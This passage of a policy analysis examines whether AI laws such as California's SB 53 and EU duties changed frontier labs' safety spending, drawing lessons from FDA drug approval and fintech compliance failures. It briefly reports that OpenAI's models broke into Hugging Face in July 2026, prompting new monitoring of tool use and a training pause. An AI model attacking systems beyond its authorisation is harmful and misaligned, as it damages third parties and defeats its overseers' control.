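The clearest changes after SB 53 and the European duties are in what labs publish. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and, according to CIO Dive, presented it as a response to SB 53 and the European code of practice. Both companies kept their older safety frameworks as separate documents.

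The law also seems to have changed what OpenAI's safety documents cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks in its Preparedness Framework and said it would address persuasion through other policies. The new document, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI), one of the risks that the European code requires developers to assess. OpenAI might have been testing for manipulation all along, in which case the law changed only the documents.

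The laws also define a catastrophe more broadly than OpenAI does. The Preparedness Framework concentrates on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, so the broader legal definition doesn't prove that the law made OpenAI test for more dangers.

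Keeping two documents could limit a lab's legal risk. California can penalize a lab for breaking its published framework, so a cautious lawyer would put the legal minimum in one document and anything more ambitious in another. OpenAI writes that its older framework may go beyond legal requirements and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for compute. Labs also have innocent reasons to separate the two, since research teams need to revise their methods more often than legislatures revise statutes. But if fear of penalties has reduced anything at the labs so far, it may be their willingness to make promises.

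An accusation against OpenAI shows why a lab might worry that a specific safety framework gives critics more grounds for complaint than a vague one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking. The company replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

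Testing has also changed, but the cause is harder to identify because several earlier events could have contributed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. California's legislature had dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53. The announcement came seven weeks after the White House accord, which does call for independent evaluation, and about four months after the Hugging Face breach.

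There is even less public evidence about staffing. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, reads Amodei's November essay as saying that Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Such a move would be an investment in safety, but Amodei connected it with pacing AI development, and neither he nor Dearnaley attributes it to a legal duty.

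In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymous summaries of the incident reports it receives, which could eventually help answer this question. But reports may rise after a law takes effect only because labs have started reporting incidents they used to keep private. The summaries also won't show which lab spent more on preventing incidents.

Researchers would struggle to compare companies that the laws cover with companies they don't. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so the natural comparison is between developers just above and just below that line. But the largest labs earn many times more, and few companies near the line train models of the required size. Comparing labs that signed the European code with Meta, which declined, is also difficult because whatever led Meta to refuse may also affect how much it spends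 on safety.

### Too many causes at once

The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. Sixteen days later OpenAI announced its pause and its costly new monitoring. A researcher who compared July with September could easily credit the fines, but several other things happened in those weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
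| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to fine |
| 7 August | OpenAI begins monitoring all Astra work that uses tools |
| Around 10 August | Senator Sanders threatens Senate action |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
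| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

The breach is the most likely cause of the August pause, because it exposed a specific fault that the new monitoring addressed. But executives who had just seen their models attack another company would probably also have expected stricter laws. The breach could have raised safety spending by revealing a danger, by raising the expected cost of regulation, or both.

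There are also very few labs to compare. Suppose executives at three of six labs feared regulation most, and those labs also made the three largest cuts to safety spending. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 20, which barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance. With five labs, two of them fearful, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

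The same few people often decide both what a lab tells legislators and what it spends. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on releases and is responsible for funding the safeguards. He can also act without waiting for the safety advisory group. At Anthropic, the founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters after the share sale, though an independent trust can elect a majority of the board (Anthropic). An executive who cares little about safety might warn against regulation and also spend little on safety, without the warning causing the low spending. Another might cut the safety budget first and blame regulation afterwards.

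The public record is also selective. Labs announce models they hold back for safety, since this makes them look responsible. They have no reason to announce a test they skipped because the results might have helped a regulator. So even if labs have announced many pauses, they could also have made many small cuts to safety work that nobody outside the labs has seen.

### The records a comparison would need

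A good before-and-after comparison would start from a surprise, such as a veto that few people expected. A surprise can change what executives expect from regulation while current legal duties and rivals' models stay the same. A law whose effective date was announced a year ahead is less useful, because labs may have already adjusted their budgets.

For each lab, a researcher would need the following for at least a year before and after the surprise:

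- **Safety investment:** chip hours, staff time and spending, with definitions fixed in advance, plus total research compute and the reason for each delayed release.
- **Expected regulation:** the probability and cost of new rules in the lab's confidential planning documents, recorded before it set the budget.
- **Actual compliance spending:** lawyers, reports and any tests that the lab ran only because a law required them.
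- **Competition:** how far the lab was behind or ahead of its nearest rival, and when rivals released models.
- **Incidents:** breaches and alarming test results, including those that the lab didn't publish.

The safety share s of lab i in period t could then be modeled as

s = a(i) + m(t) + b × B + c × K + d × R + g × H + error

Here a(i) is the lab's usual share, and m(t) is anything that affects all labs in that period. B is the expected cost of regulation, K is actual compliance spending, R is pressure from rivals and H is a measure of recent incidents. If the claim is right, b should be negative. If every lab revised its expectations by the same amount, m(t) would absorb the change and the researcher couldn't estimate b, so the surprise has to affect some labs' expectations more than others'.

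Suppose safety's average share of spending falls from 6 to 5 percent at labs whose executives became much more worried about regulation, and rises from 6 to 6.5 percent at the others. The estimated effect of the worry is then a fall of 1.5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researcher could partly check this by comparing their trends in the year before.

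Suppose six labs, three in each group, report every two weeks, and a lab's safety share typically varies by 2 percentage points between reports. If the reports were independent, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 points. But one large training run can lower a lab's safety share for months, so a year of reports might contain only as much information as four independent ones. The smallest difference the study could reliably detect would then rise to about 3.2 points. If all three worried labs cut their safety share from 6 to 3 percent, the researcher would still have about a one-in-four chance of missing it.

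## Compliance in the drug industry and in fintech

Comparing frontier labs can't settle the question, because there are too few of them and their history is too short. Drug companies have had a strict regulator for much longer than frontier labs have existed. Fintech companies, which use new technology to provide financial services, have faced strict regulators while growing very fast. People in both industries warned that regulation would hold companies back, and researchers or investigators later examined what happened.

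### Proof that a drug works

Since 1938 American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe. According to a history by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the 1938 law let officials block a drug or delay it by asking for more data. In 1962 Congress also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works for the condition on its label, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. Companies now had to wait for the agency's approval before selling a drug, and the agency had 180 days to decide. The amendments also provided for regular factory inspections and required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938.

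The law grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the industry's high profits and misleading advertisements, described in Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962*. It passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old safety rules, so the disaster was a poor argument for testing whether drugs work.

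Drug companies fought hardest against Kefauver's plan to weaken their patents, which Congress dropped. The American Medical Association opposed requiring proof of effectiveness because it thought practicing doctors should judge whether a drug worked. By the 1970s critics were complaining more broadly of a "drug lag", with Americans waiting for medicines that Europeans could already buy. American companies increasingly launched new drugs abroad first. They couldn't export a drug that the FDA hadn't approved, so they also had to build factories abroad.

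By 1976 developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. But the law wasn't the only reason the cost rose. The economist Sam Peltzman, a prominent critic of the law, estimated that it had doubled the cost. If he was right, and later rules added little, other causes such as inflation and more difficult research multiplied the cost by another 5 to 10.

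### The drugs that never appeared

Peltzman published his estimate in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs made of a single compound that nobody had sold before.

| Period | New chemical entities per year |
|---|---|
| 1951–1954 | 39 |
| 1955–1958 | 42 |
| 1959–1962 | 44 |
| 1963–1966 | 17 |
| 1967–1970 | 15 |

The average number of new drugs fell 62 percent, from 42 a year before the law to 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the difference to the law. He also concluded that useless drugs were as common as before. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports his estimate that sickness and death the missing drugs could have prevented cost a net $300 million to $400 million a year, and that weaker competition added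 $50 million a year to drug prices.

Economists soon began to argue about these results. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* in the same journal. Officials and legislators were less interested, and a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes their reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

One weakness is that the decline began after 1959, before the law existed, and the average of 44 for 1959 to 1962 obscures this. Companies may already have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more cautious regardless of the law.

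Britain is a rough comparison because it didn't require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American companies would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. Peltzman's estimate of the cost therefore looks reasonable, but he probably blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs.

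Peltzman's claim about useless drugs is harder to defend. He reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a drug that didn't work, and he found that older drugs hadn't lost sales as useless ones would. But many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and be satisfied with it. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31 percent. Patients had been paying for these drugs and perhaps going without better ones.

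A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a cure. Patients lost less than the 62 percent suggests if the law mostly discouraged minor variations, but they may have lost more if it discouraged some cures.

In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He also argued that a full accounting must include the unsafe or ineffective treatments, outside the FDA's control, that people use while they wait for an approved one. Delaying a good drug therefore harms both the patients who get nothing and those who turn to something worse.

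The 1962 law removed many useless drugs and kept others off the market, but it also delayed or prevented some useful ones, so it isn't certain that total harm fell. Patients whom a missing drug would have saved are harder to count than patients whom a bad drug has injured. An official is likely to face a scandal for approving a dangerous drug but usually not for delaying a good one, so the agency has a reason to err on the side of delay.

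### Why companies came to value approval

Peltzman treated the law mostly as a burden. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued instead that the agency's power rested on its reputation with doctors, scientists and the public. Because the FDA refused drugs that hadn't passed demanding trials, doctors could trust the ones it approved, and companies came to value approval as a mark of quality.

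A little arithmetic shows when a company would want such a regulator. Let v be what buyers would pay for a drug that they know works, and q the share of new drugs that do. If buyers can't tell good drugs from useless ones, they will pay only q × v for either. Suppose an approval process costs c per unit sold and always identifies the drugs that work. A company with a working drug then earns v − c, so it is better off with the process when

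c < v × (1 − q)

Approval is worth up to 31 percent of the price of a good drug if 31 percent of drugs are useless, as in the FDA's review, but at most 5 percent if only 5 percent are useless. Approval is therefore most valuable to honest companies when buyers have good reason to be suspicious and can't easily check the drugs themselves.

Under these conditions, a company can spend heavily on trials because of a regulation and still earn more than it would without it. Trials are also partly a safety investment, since they can reveal dangerous side effects and lead a company to abandon a drug. Companies that can't afford the trials gain less from the system. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that American drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, and that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks.

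A regulator's mark of quality is only as reliable as the regulator's ability to detect cheating, as a scandal at Ranbaxy showed. Ranbaxy was an Indian manufacturer that sold generic drugs in the United States. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million.

Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which show whether a drug will still be good on its expiry date. A company is supposed to store samples and test them at intervals of several months. An official reading Ranbaxy's file would have seen a complete set of tests, even though the company did some of them weeks or months after the dates it reported, and did others on the same day or within a few days of each other.

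Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy employee, reported the company to the FDA in 2005, eight years before its guilty plea. Although the FDA could inspect factories and demand records, it still depended heavily on someone who had seen how the company produced its data. Ranbaxy had spent money on documents that made its drugs look compliant without making them safer. The harm to patients was hard to trace because a doctor may blame the disease when a weak pill fails.

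### Growth before checks

A young app-only bank competes partly on how quickly people can open an account. Each extra question leads some applicants to give up, and the bank loses their business immediately. If it lets in a money launderer, most of the harm falls on the victims of the underlying crime. Founders therefore have good reason to think that compliance slows growth, even if they don't expect the rules to ruin them.

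Monzo, a British bank of this kind, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. In its *Final Notice* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £21.1 million and said that it had kept its checks light to minimise "friction" for new customers. In early 2019 Monzo stopped requiring applicants to pass an address check, and some gave Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as their home address.

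Monzo dropped the check because about 20 percent of its existing customers had failed it, and the bank concluded that failure wasn't a reliable sign of criminal intent. But 47 percent of the customers it considered higher risk had failed, so a customer who failed was more than twice as likely as the average customer to be in the higher-risk group. The check was crude but informative. If Monzo had enforced it, the bank could have lost up to a fifth of its customers, unless they had another way to prove where they lived.

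Monzo was also slow to adopt a better test. In August 2018 it compared 69,685 customers with a national fraud database and found that 8.72 percent matched. According to the FCA, the bank had known since then that it would "significantly benefit" from joining the database, but it didn't start using it to screen new customers until July 2020. In the meantime, its customers included people whom other companies had already reported for suspected fraud.

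Starling, another British app-based bank, grew from 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) fined it £29 million. Since 2017 Starling had been checking customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the British sanctions list, because someone had set up the software incorrectly. In 2021 it had also agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its checks, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts.

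An outside consultancy found that Starling's engineers, who had to change the systems, didn't know about this restriction. The team responsible for preventing financial crime was understaffed. Some of the information managers received was about how to reduce or remove the restriction, rather than whether it was working. These details suggest that managers saw the restriction as an obstacle. But much of the failure looks like inexperience, since a bank that deliberately ignored the sanctions list would have no reason to check 39 names.

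### Binance and the cost of compliance

The documents are clearest about Binance, which became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The company and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking American laws against money laundering. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty Pleas*, Garland said that Binance's leaders understood the law and concluded that obeying it would stifle the company's growth. Zhao wrote to colleagues in 2019 that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

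Binance's spending decisions followed from this belief. According to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), customers could trade for years after giving only an email address, and the company never filed a report of a suspicious transaction. One employee joked in a chat that Binance needed a banner inviting people who found it hard to launder drug money. The company processed almost $900 million in trades between American users and users in Iran.

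This resembles the claim about AI labs, in that executives believed regulation would hurt their position in the market and so spent too little on preventing harm. But Zhao doesn't seem to have expected ruin. He told senior managers that the United States represented 20 to 30 percent of potential revenue, so blocking American users would have left most of the business intact. His belief about the cost was probably accurate. Better information about the law wouldn't have changed his mind, although a higher chance of punishment might have.

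A company that cares only about money gains by breaking a rule if the chance of punishment is less than its gain divided by the penalty. Starling earned about £900,000 from customers it shouldn't have accepted, so a fine of £29 million would deter such a bank if the chance of punishment was above about 3 percent. Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users and had to pay $4.3 billion. On those figures, breaking the law would have been profitable unless the chance of punishment was above 37 percent.

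Both percentages are probably too low. Starling's £900,000 leaves out whatever it saved by employing too few people to prevent financial crime, and its fine also covered the faulty sanctions checks. Binance's $1.6 billion leaves out the value of becoming the largest exchange, which helped it attract customers elsewhere. Zhao himself spent four months in prison in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

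Outsiders know what Binance's leaders thought only because prosecutors obtained their messages. In 2019, the company announced that it would block American users. Employees then helped the biggest American traders hide their location, and Binance later relabeled its American users as "UNKWN" in an internal report. Anyone relying on its public statements would have concluded that Binance had accepted the cost of compliance. If a frontier lab cut its safety work because of regulation, its public statements might be just as misleading.

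### After the regulator arrived

Compliance didn't stop Monzo from growing. In August 2020 the FCA barred Monzo from accepting high-risk customers, and lifted the last restrictions in February 2025. During that time Monzo hired many more people to prevent financial crime and reviewed its existing customers. Its number of customers rose from 5.8 million in February 2022 to more than 12 million by April 2025, and its revenue more than doubled between February 2022 and March 2023.

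Monzo might have grown even faster without the restrictions. Some of its growth also came from breaking them, though the more than 33,000 accounts it opened in breach were few compared with the millions of customers it gained. Officials also relaxed the restrictions in stages as Monzo's systems improved. Even so, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that proper checks would have ruined the business.

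Neither notice gives how much the banks spent in total on repairs, and the evidence on harm is incomplete. In January 2021 Monzo recorded that about 53,600 customers had failed the fraud-database check, and it planned to close the accounts of more than half of them. Those closures probably prevented some fraud. The number of prohibited accounts at Starling fell sharply after the bank introduced automatic daily checks in 2023, but Starling didn't report a month without any until April 2024. These figures measure broken rules and suspicious customers, not laundered money, and a criminal whom Starling rejected could have opened an account at another bank.

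### Customers who move to another lender

Regulation can also move business to companies that the rules don't cover. The best measurement of this comes from the American mortgage market. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits, so most bank regulation doesn't apply to them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, report that these lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

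After the financial crisis, American banks had to hold more capital, meaning money from their owners that can absorb losses. Banks that started with little had to raise more. Buchak and colleagues could therefore compare counties whose banks faced heavy pressure with counties whose banks faced less, as Seru (2019) explains in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*. Where the pressure was heavier, banks retreated further from mortgages and shadow banks gained more business.

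The researchers examined three other changes in the same way: new rules on the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past loans, and the closure of a lenient supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. They then used a model of the whole market to estimate that regulation accounted for about 60 percent of shadow banks' growth and better technology for about 30 percent.

The comparison between counties is strong evidence that regulation moved some business, but the 60 percent figure depends on the model. An earlier draft gave 55 percent for regulation and 35 percent for technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. Sarto and Wang (2023) found another cause, falling interest rates. Banks can borrow cheaply from depositors, but this advantage shrinks as rates fall. If falling rates explain some of the growth, a model that leaves them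 out may overstate the effect of regulation or technology.

Strict supervision doesn't always make banks lend less. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, also studied the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which moved its banks to a stricter agency. The banks then lent more to small businesses, and only part of the increase came from money moved out of mortgages. Granja and Leuz suggest that supervisors made managers fix problems they had neglected. A bank could therefore lose mortgage customers to a shadow bank and still become a better lender to small businesses.

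None of this shows that total harm rose when business moved. A shadow bank that fails doesn't lose anyone's deposits, so its risks differ from a bank's. But a regulator that looks only at the companies it supervises could see risky lending fall while much of it continues elsewhere.

### A regulator that helps companies raise money

British officials have tried to make regulation that slows young companies less. In 2015 the FCA announced a "regulatory sandbox", in which selected companies test a product on a limited number of real customers for six months. Each company has a case officer who explains the rules and helps with its application for permission to operate. The FCA monitors the test and can learn about a product's risks before the product reaches the mass market.

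*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied whether admission to the FCA's sandbox helped companies raise money. The FCA chooses promising companies, so comparing them with all other companies would be biased. The study instead compared companies that had entered with companies that would enter later, using 56 start-ups in five groups between 2014 and 2019. After entry, a company raised about 15 percent more capital than those still waiting, or about $700,000 for an average-sized deal. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox companies and 158 similar ones that never entered, gave almost the same result.

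The chance that a company raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 percent. This increase of about half is hard to reconcile with only 15 percent more capital unless the typical deal became much smaller. The 15 percent estimate is based on the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. Because companies raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, this estimate depends partly on whether the amount is in dollars or thousands of dollars. The change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

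Cornelli and colleagues think investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. Most of the gain came in the first two quarters, before a company could show much progress. Small and young companies, which are harder for investors to judge, gained more. After entry, companies also had more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from outside Britain, who would have known less about them. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officer's advice was useful too. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version, also reports higher survival rates and more patents.

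Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favorable conclusion. Sandbox companies did better than similar outsiders, but no better after the sandbox than before it, so the FCA may simply have chosen good companies. The fundraising comparison included only 38 sandbox companies and could have missed a moderate effect. Hellmann and colleagues did find that after a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money, perhaps because they could copy solutions the regulator had already accepted.

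Neither study measured harm to customers, so the sandbox may have helped companies without making their products safer. Still, the results count against the view that contact with a regulator always puts a young company at a disadvantage.

### How AI labs differ

Five differences determine how much of this history applies to frontier labs.

| | Drugs | Fintech | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Required for each new drug | A bank needs a license, but usually not for each product | Not required in California or New York; the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
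| Measurable harm | Trials measure benefits and common side effects | Reported fraud is countable; most laundering is hidden | Everyday errors are countable; catastrophes are too rare |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the patient | Mainly victims of crime | Possibly people who never used the model |
| Power to inspect | Factories and test records | Records, outside reviewers and limits on new customers | State officials rely mostly on labs' reports; the EU can evaluate models |
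| Rivals outside the rules | Few, because anyone selling in the country needs approval | Shadow banks and offshore exchanges | Foreign developers of models that anyone can download |

The drug industry's experience with approval is the hardest to apply to AI labs. A drug trial answers a fairly clear question, whether patients who take the drug do better than those who don't. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model will help cause a catastrophe in five years. If officials approved models based on weak tests, approval would cause the delays that drug companies complained about and provide less reliable information than drug trials do.

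Approval would also be worth less to a lab commercially. A drug company gains from approval because patients want to know that a pill will work. Someone who buys a chatbot can see whether it writes decent code, and a rare catastrophe might mainly hurt other people, so she may pay little extra for a model that an official has certified against biological weapons. Large customers such as hospitals and banks might pay more, especially if they fear being blamed for their supplier's mistakes. Frontier labs also need official approval much less than start-ups do to attract investors, so the results of the British sandbox are more relevant to small developers.

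The fintech cases are closer to AI in who gets harmed. Money laundering, like a model that helps an attacker, mostly hurts people who aren't the company's customers, so customers put little pressure on the company to be careful. Under those conditions, Monzo, Starling and Binance all let their checks fall behind their growth. Monzo and Starling improved after a regulator examined their systems and restricted which customers they could accept. A frontier lab whose release schedule is ahead of its safety tests has similar incentives, whether or not there is regulation to fear.

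Inspection matters in both industries, and there is no obvious reason it would matter less in AI. The FCA found many of Monzo's and Starling's problems by reviewing their systems and requiring them to hire outside experts. Ranbaxy's false dates show why inspectors also need original test records and protected whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but a published summary of risk assessments could look complete even if the tests behind it were poor. AI lab inspectors would have a harder job than the FDA's, because a factory makes the same pill every day while a lab may change its model every few weeks.

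AI policymakers can reasonably worry about customers moving to less regulated companies, but they shouldn't apply the 60 percent figure to AI. A new mortgage lender can borrow money and use standard software, and American shadow banks could sell many of their loans to government-backed companies. A new frontier developer needs scarce staff and billions of dollars' worth of chips, so customers leaving American labs would mostly have to move to existing developers. However, they can switch quickly once such a developer has published a model.

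The FDA largely avoids this problem by regulating the sale of drugs. A Swiss company that wants to sell to American patients needs the same approval as a company in New Jersey. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign providers that put their models on the European market. This works less well for a model whose weights are free to download, because there may be no seller to fine and no shipment to stop at the border.

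Drug regulation also shows that a rule can do substantial harm without ruining the companies that must obey it. American drug makers remained profitable while the number of new drugs fell, so much of the harm fell on patients who needed the missing drugs. If strict AI rules delayed useful models, the labs might likewise survive comfortably while their customers waited. Executives could then be right that regulation would slow innovation, even if they were wrong that it would destroy their companies.

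## Whether common rules create a level playing field

If executives fear a law mainly because it would help their rivals, a law that binds the rivals too should remove the fear. People who favor regulation often answer the competition argument this way, in three steps:

1. Labs spend too little on safety because a lab that restrains itself alone loses ground.
2. A common rule, which binds every competing lab at the same time, removes that loss.
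3. A lab that cares about safety should therefore welcome a common rule.

Common rules would create a level playing field, in which no company gains by doing less on safety than its rivals because all must meet the same minimum. Amodei makes a version of this argument in remarks quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, warning that even if most labs operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

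The first step is only partly true, since OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November each delayed training without waiting for the other, though the delays lasted only weeks. The third step requires less of a lab than it seems to, because even a lab that cares only about profit should want a rule that makes both labs choose high safety. In the two-lab game, each lab earns 45 if both choose high safety and 42 if both choose low. Most of the disagreement is about the second step, because some rivals may escape the rule.

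If the argument is right, an executive who fears losing to rivals should ask for a rule that covers more companies, and has no reason to oppose regulation in general.

### What the labs have proposed

Some executives have asked for common rules. Over five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three want independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release and want the United States to take the lead. They disagree about how much power the government should have.

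Anthropic proposes regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. In September, Amodei added a three-stage plan. First, labs would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do even if other labs did not. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei makes the level-playing-field argument when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

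By November he had turned this into five principles for legislation. According to Stanton, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors and how fast the whole industry advanced. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on more capable ones.

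OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on the state laws, with a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models. In September, OpenAI went further and asked for mandatory national rules and "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the company wants these requirements to apply to both itself and its competitors.

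Google DeepMind's Hassabis prefers a body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Under his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, labs would at first voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. He also wants labs to be encouraged to give safety research "sufficient resourcing", but he doesn't name an amount.

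| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test | A government agency or testers it licenses | CAISI and independent assessors | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
| Mandatory? | Yes | Yes | After a voluntary period |
| Limits on speed | On self-improvement and on the industry's pace | Shared conditions for slowing or stopping | The body could coordinate a slowdown |

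The labs recently gained a selfish reason to want settled rules. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies' talks began before Amodei's September essay. But *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against such a body.

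A binding common rule may be years away. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

### When a lab should support a rule

The two-lab game can show how confident a lab has to be that a rule will really be common. Suppose a proposed rule would require high safety spending. With probability q, it turns out to bind only Lab A, which then earns 31 while its rival spends little and earns 56. Otherwise it binds both labs and Lab A earns 45. Lab A's expected profit under the rule is

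45 × (1 − q) + 31 × q = 45 − 14q

Without the rule, both labs choose low safety and Lab A earns 42. It should support the rule if

45 − 14q > 42, or q < 3/14, which is about 0.21

The lab gains 3 if the rule works and loses 11 if the rule binds it alone, so its executives should support the rule only if they think the first outcome is nearly four times as likely as the second. If they put the chance of being bound alone at 30 percent, they should oppose the rule, even though the lab would be better off if it worked.

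The threshold comes from invented profits, and it changes with the circumstances:

| Change to the game | Support the rule if | q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 − 14q > 42 | 0.21 |
| Complying costs the lab a further 1 | 44 − 14q > 42 | 0.14 |
| Without a rule, improvised government orders cost 2 | 45 − 14q > 40 | 0.36 |
| The lab values the reduced danger at 4 if both are careful | 49 − 18q > 42 | 0.39 |

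If complying made the lab worse off by a further 3 or more, for instance through a long wait, it would oppose even a rule that was certain to bind everyone. Caring about safety raises the threshold in the last row but doesn't remove it. The third step of the argument is therefore too strong, because a lab can care about safety and still sensibly reject a rule that its rivals are likely to escape.

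The calculation also suggests a better way to judge what executives say. Executives who cite competition as their only objection to a rule should drop that objection if the rule is extended to cover more of their competitors. If they still object, they probably dislike the cost of the rule itself or have another reason they haven't mentioned.

### Rivals that escape the rule

An American law might never bind a Chinese lab that sells outside the United States, so q is close to 1 for that rival. But a lab has several rivals, and we can roughly reinterpret q as the share of its competition that comes from companies outside the rule. A lab should then support the rule if that share is less than about 21 percent.

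Hassabis would apply the rules to all frontier models sold in the United States, wherever they are made, and this could make a large difference. Suppose a lab does 60 percent of its business at home and 40 percent abroad, and a foreign developer accounts for half of the competition in both places. If the rule applies only to American companies, half of the lab's competition is exempt and the lab should oppose the rule. If the rule covers everyone who sells in America, the exempt share falls to half of 40 percent, or 20 percent, which is just below the threshold.

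The damage also depends on how much an exempt rival can take from a regulated lab. If a chip shortage limited the foreign lab to taking 7 from Lab A instead of 14, the threshold would double to 0.43. That is the reasoning behind Amodei's plan to combine domestic rules with export controls, limits on China's remote use of data centers, and stronger protection against theft and distillation. His plan makes more sense than treating China as a reason to have no rules, though it depends on controls that Nvidia and others oppose.

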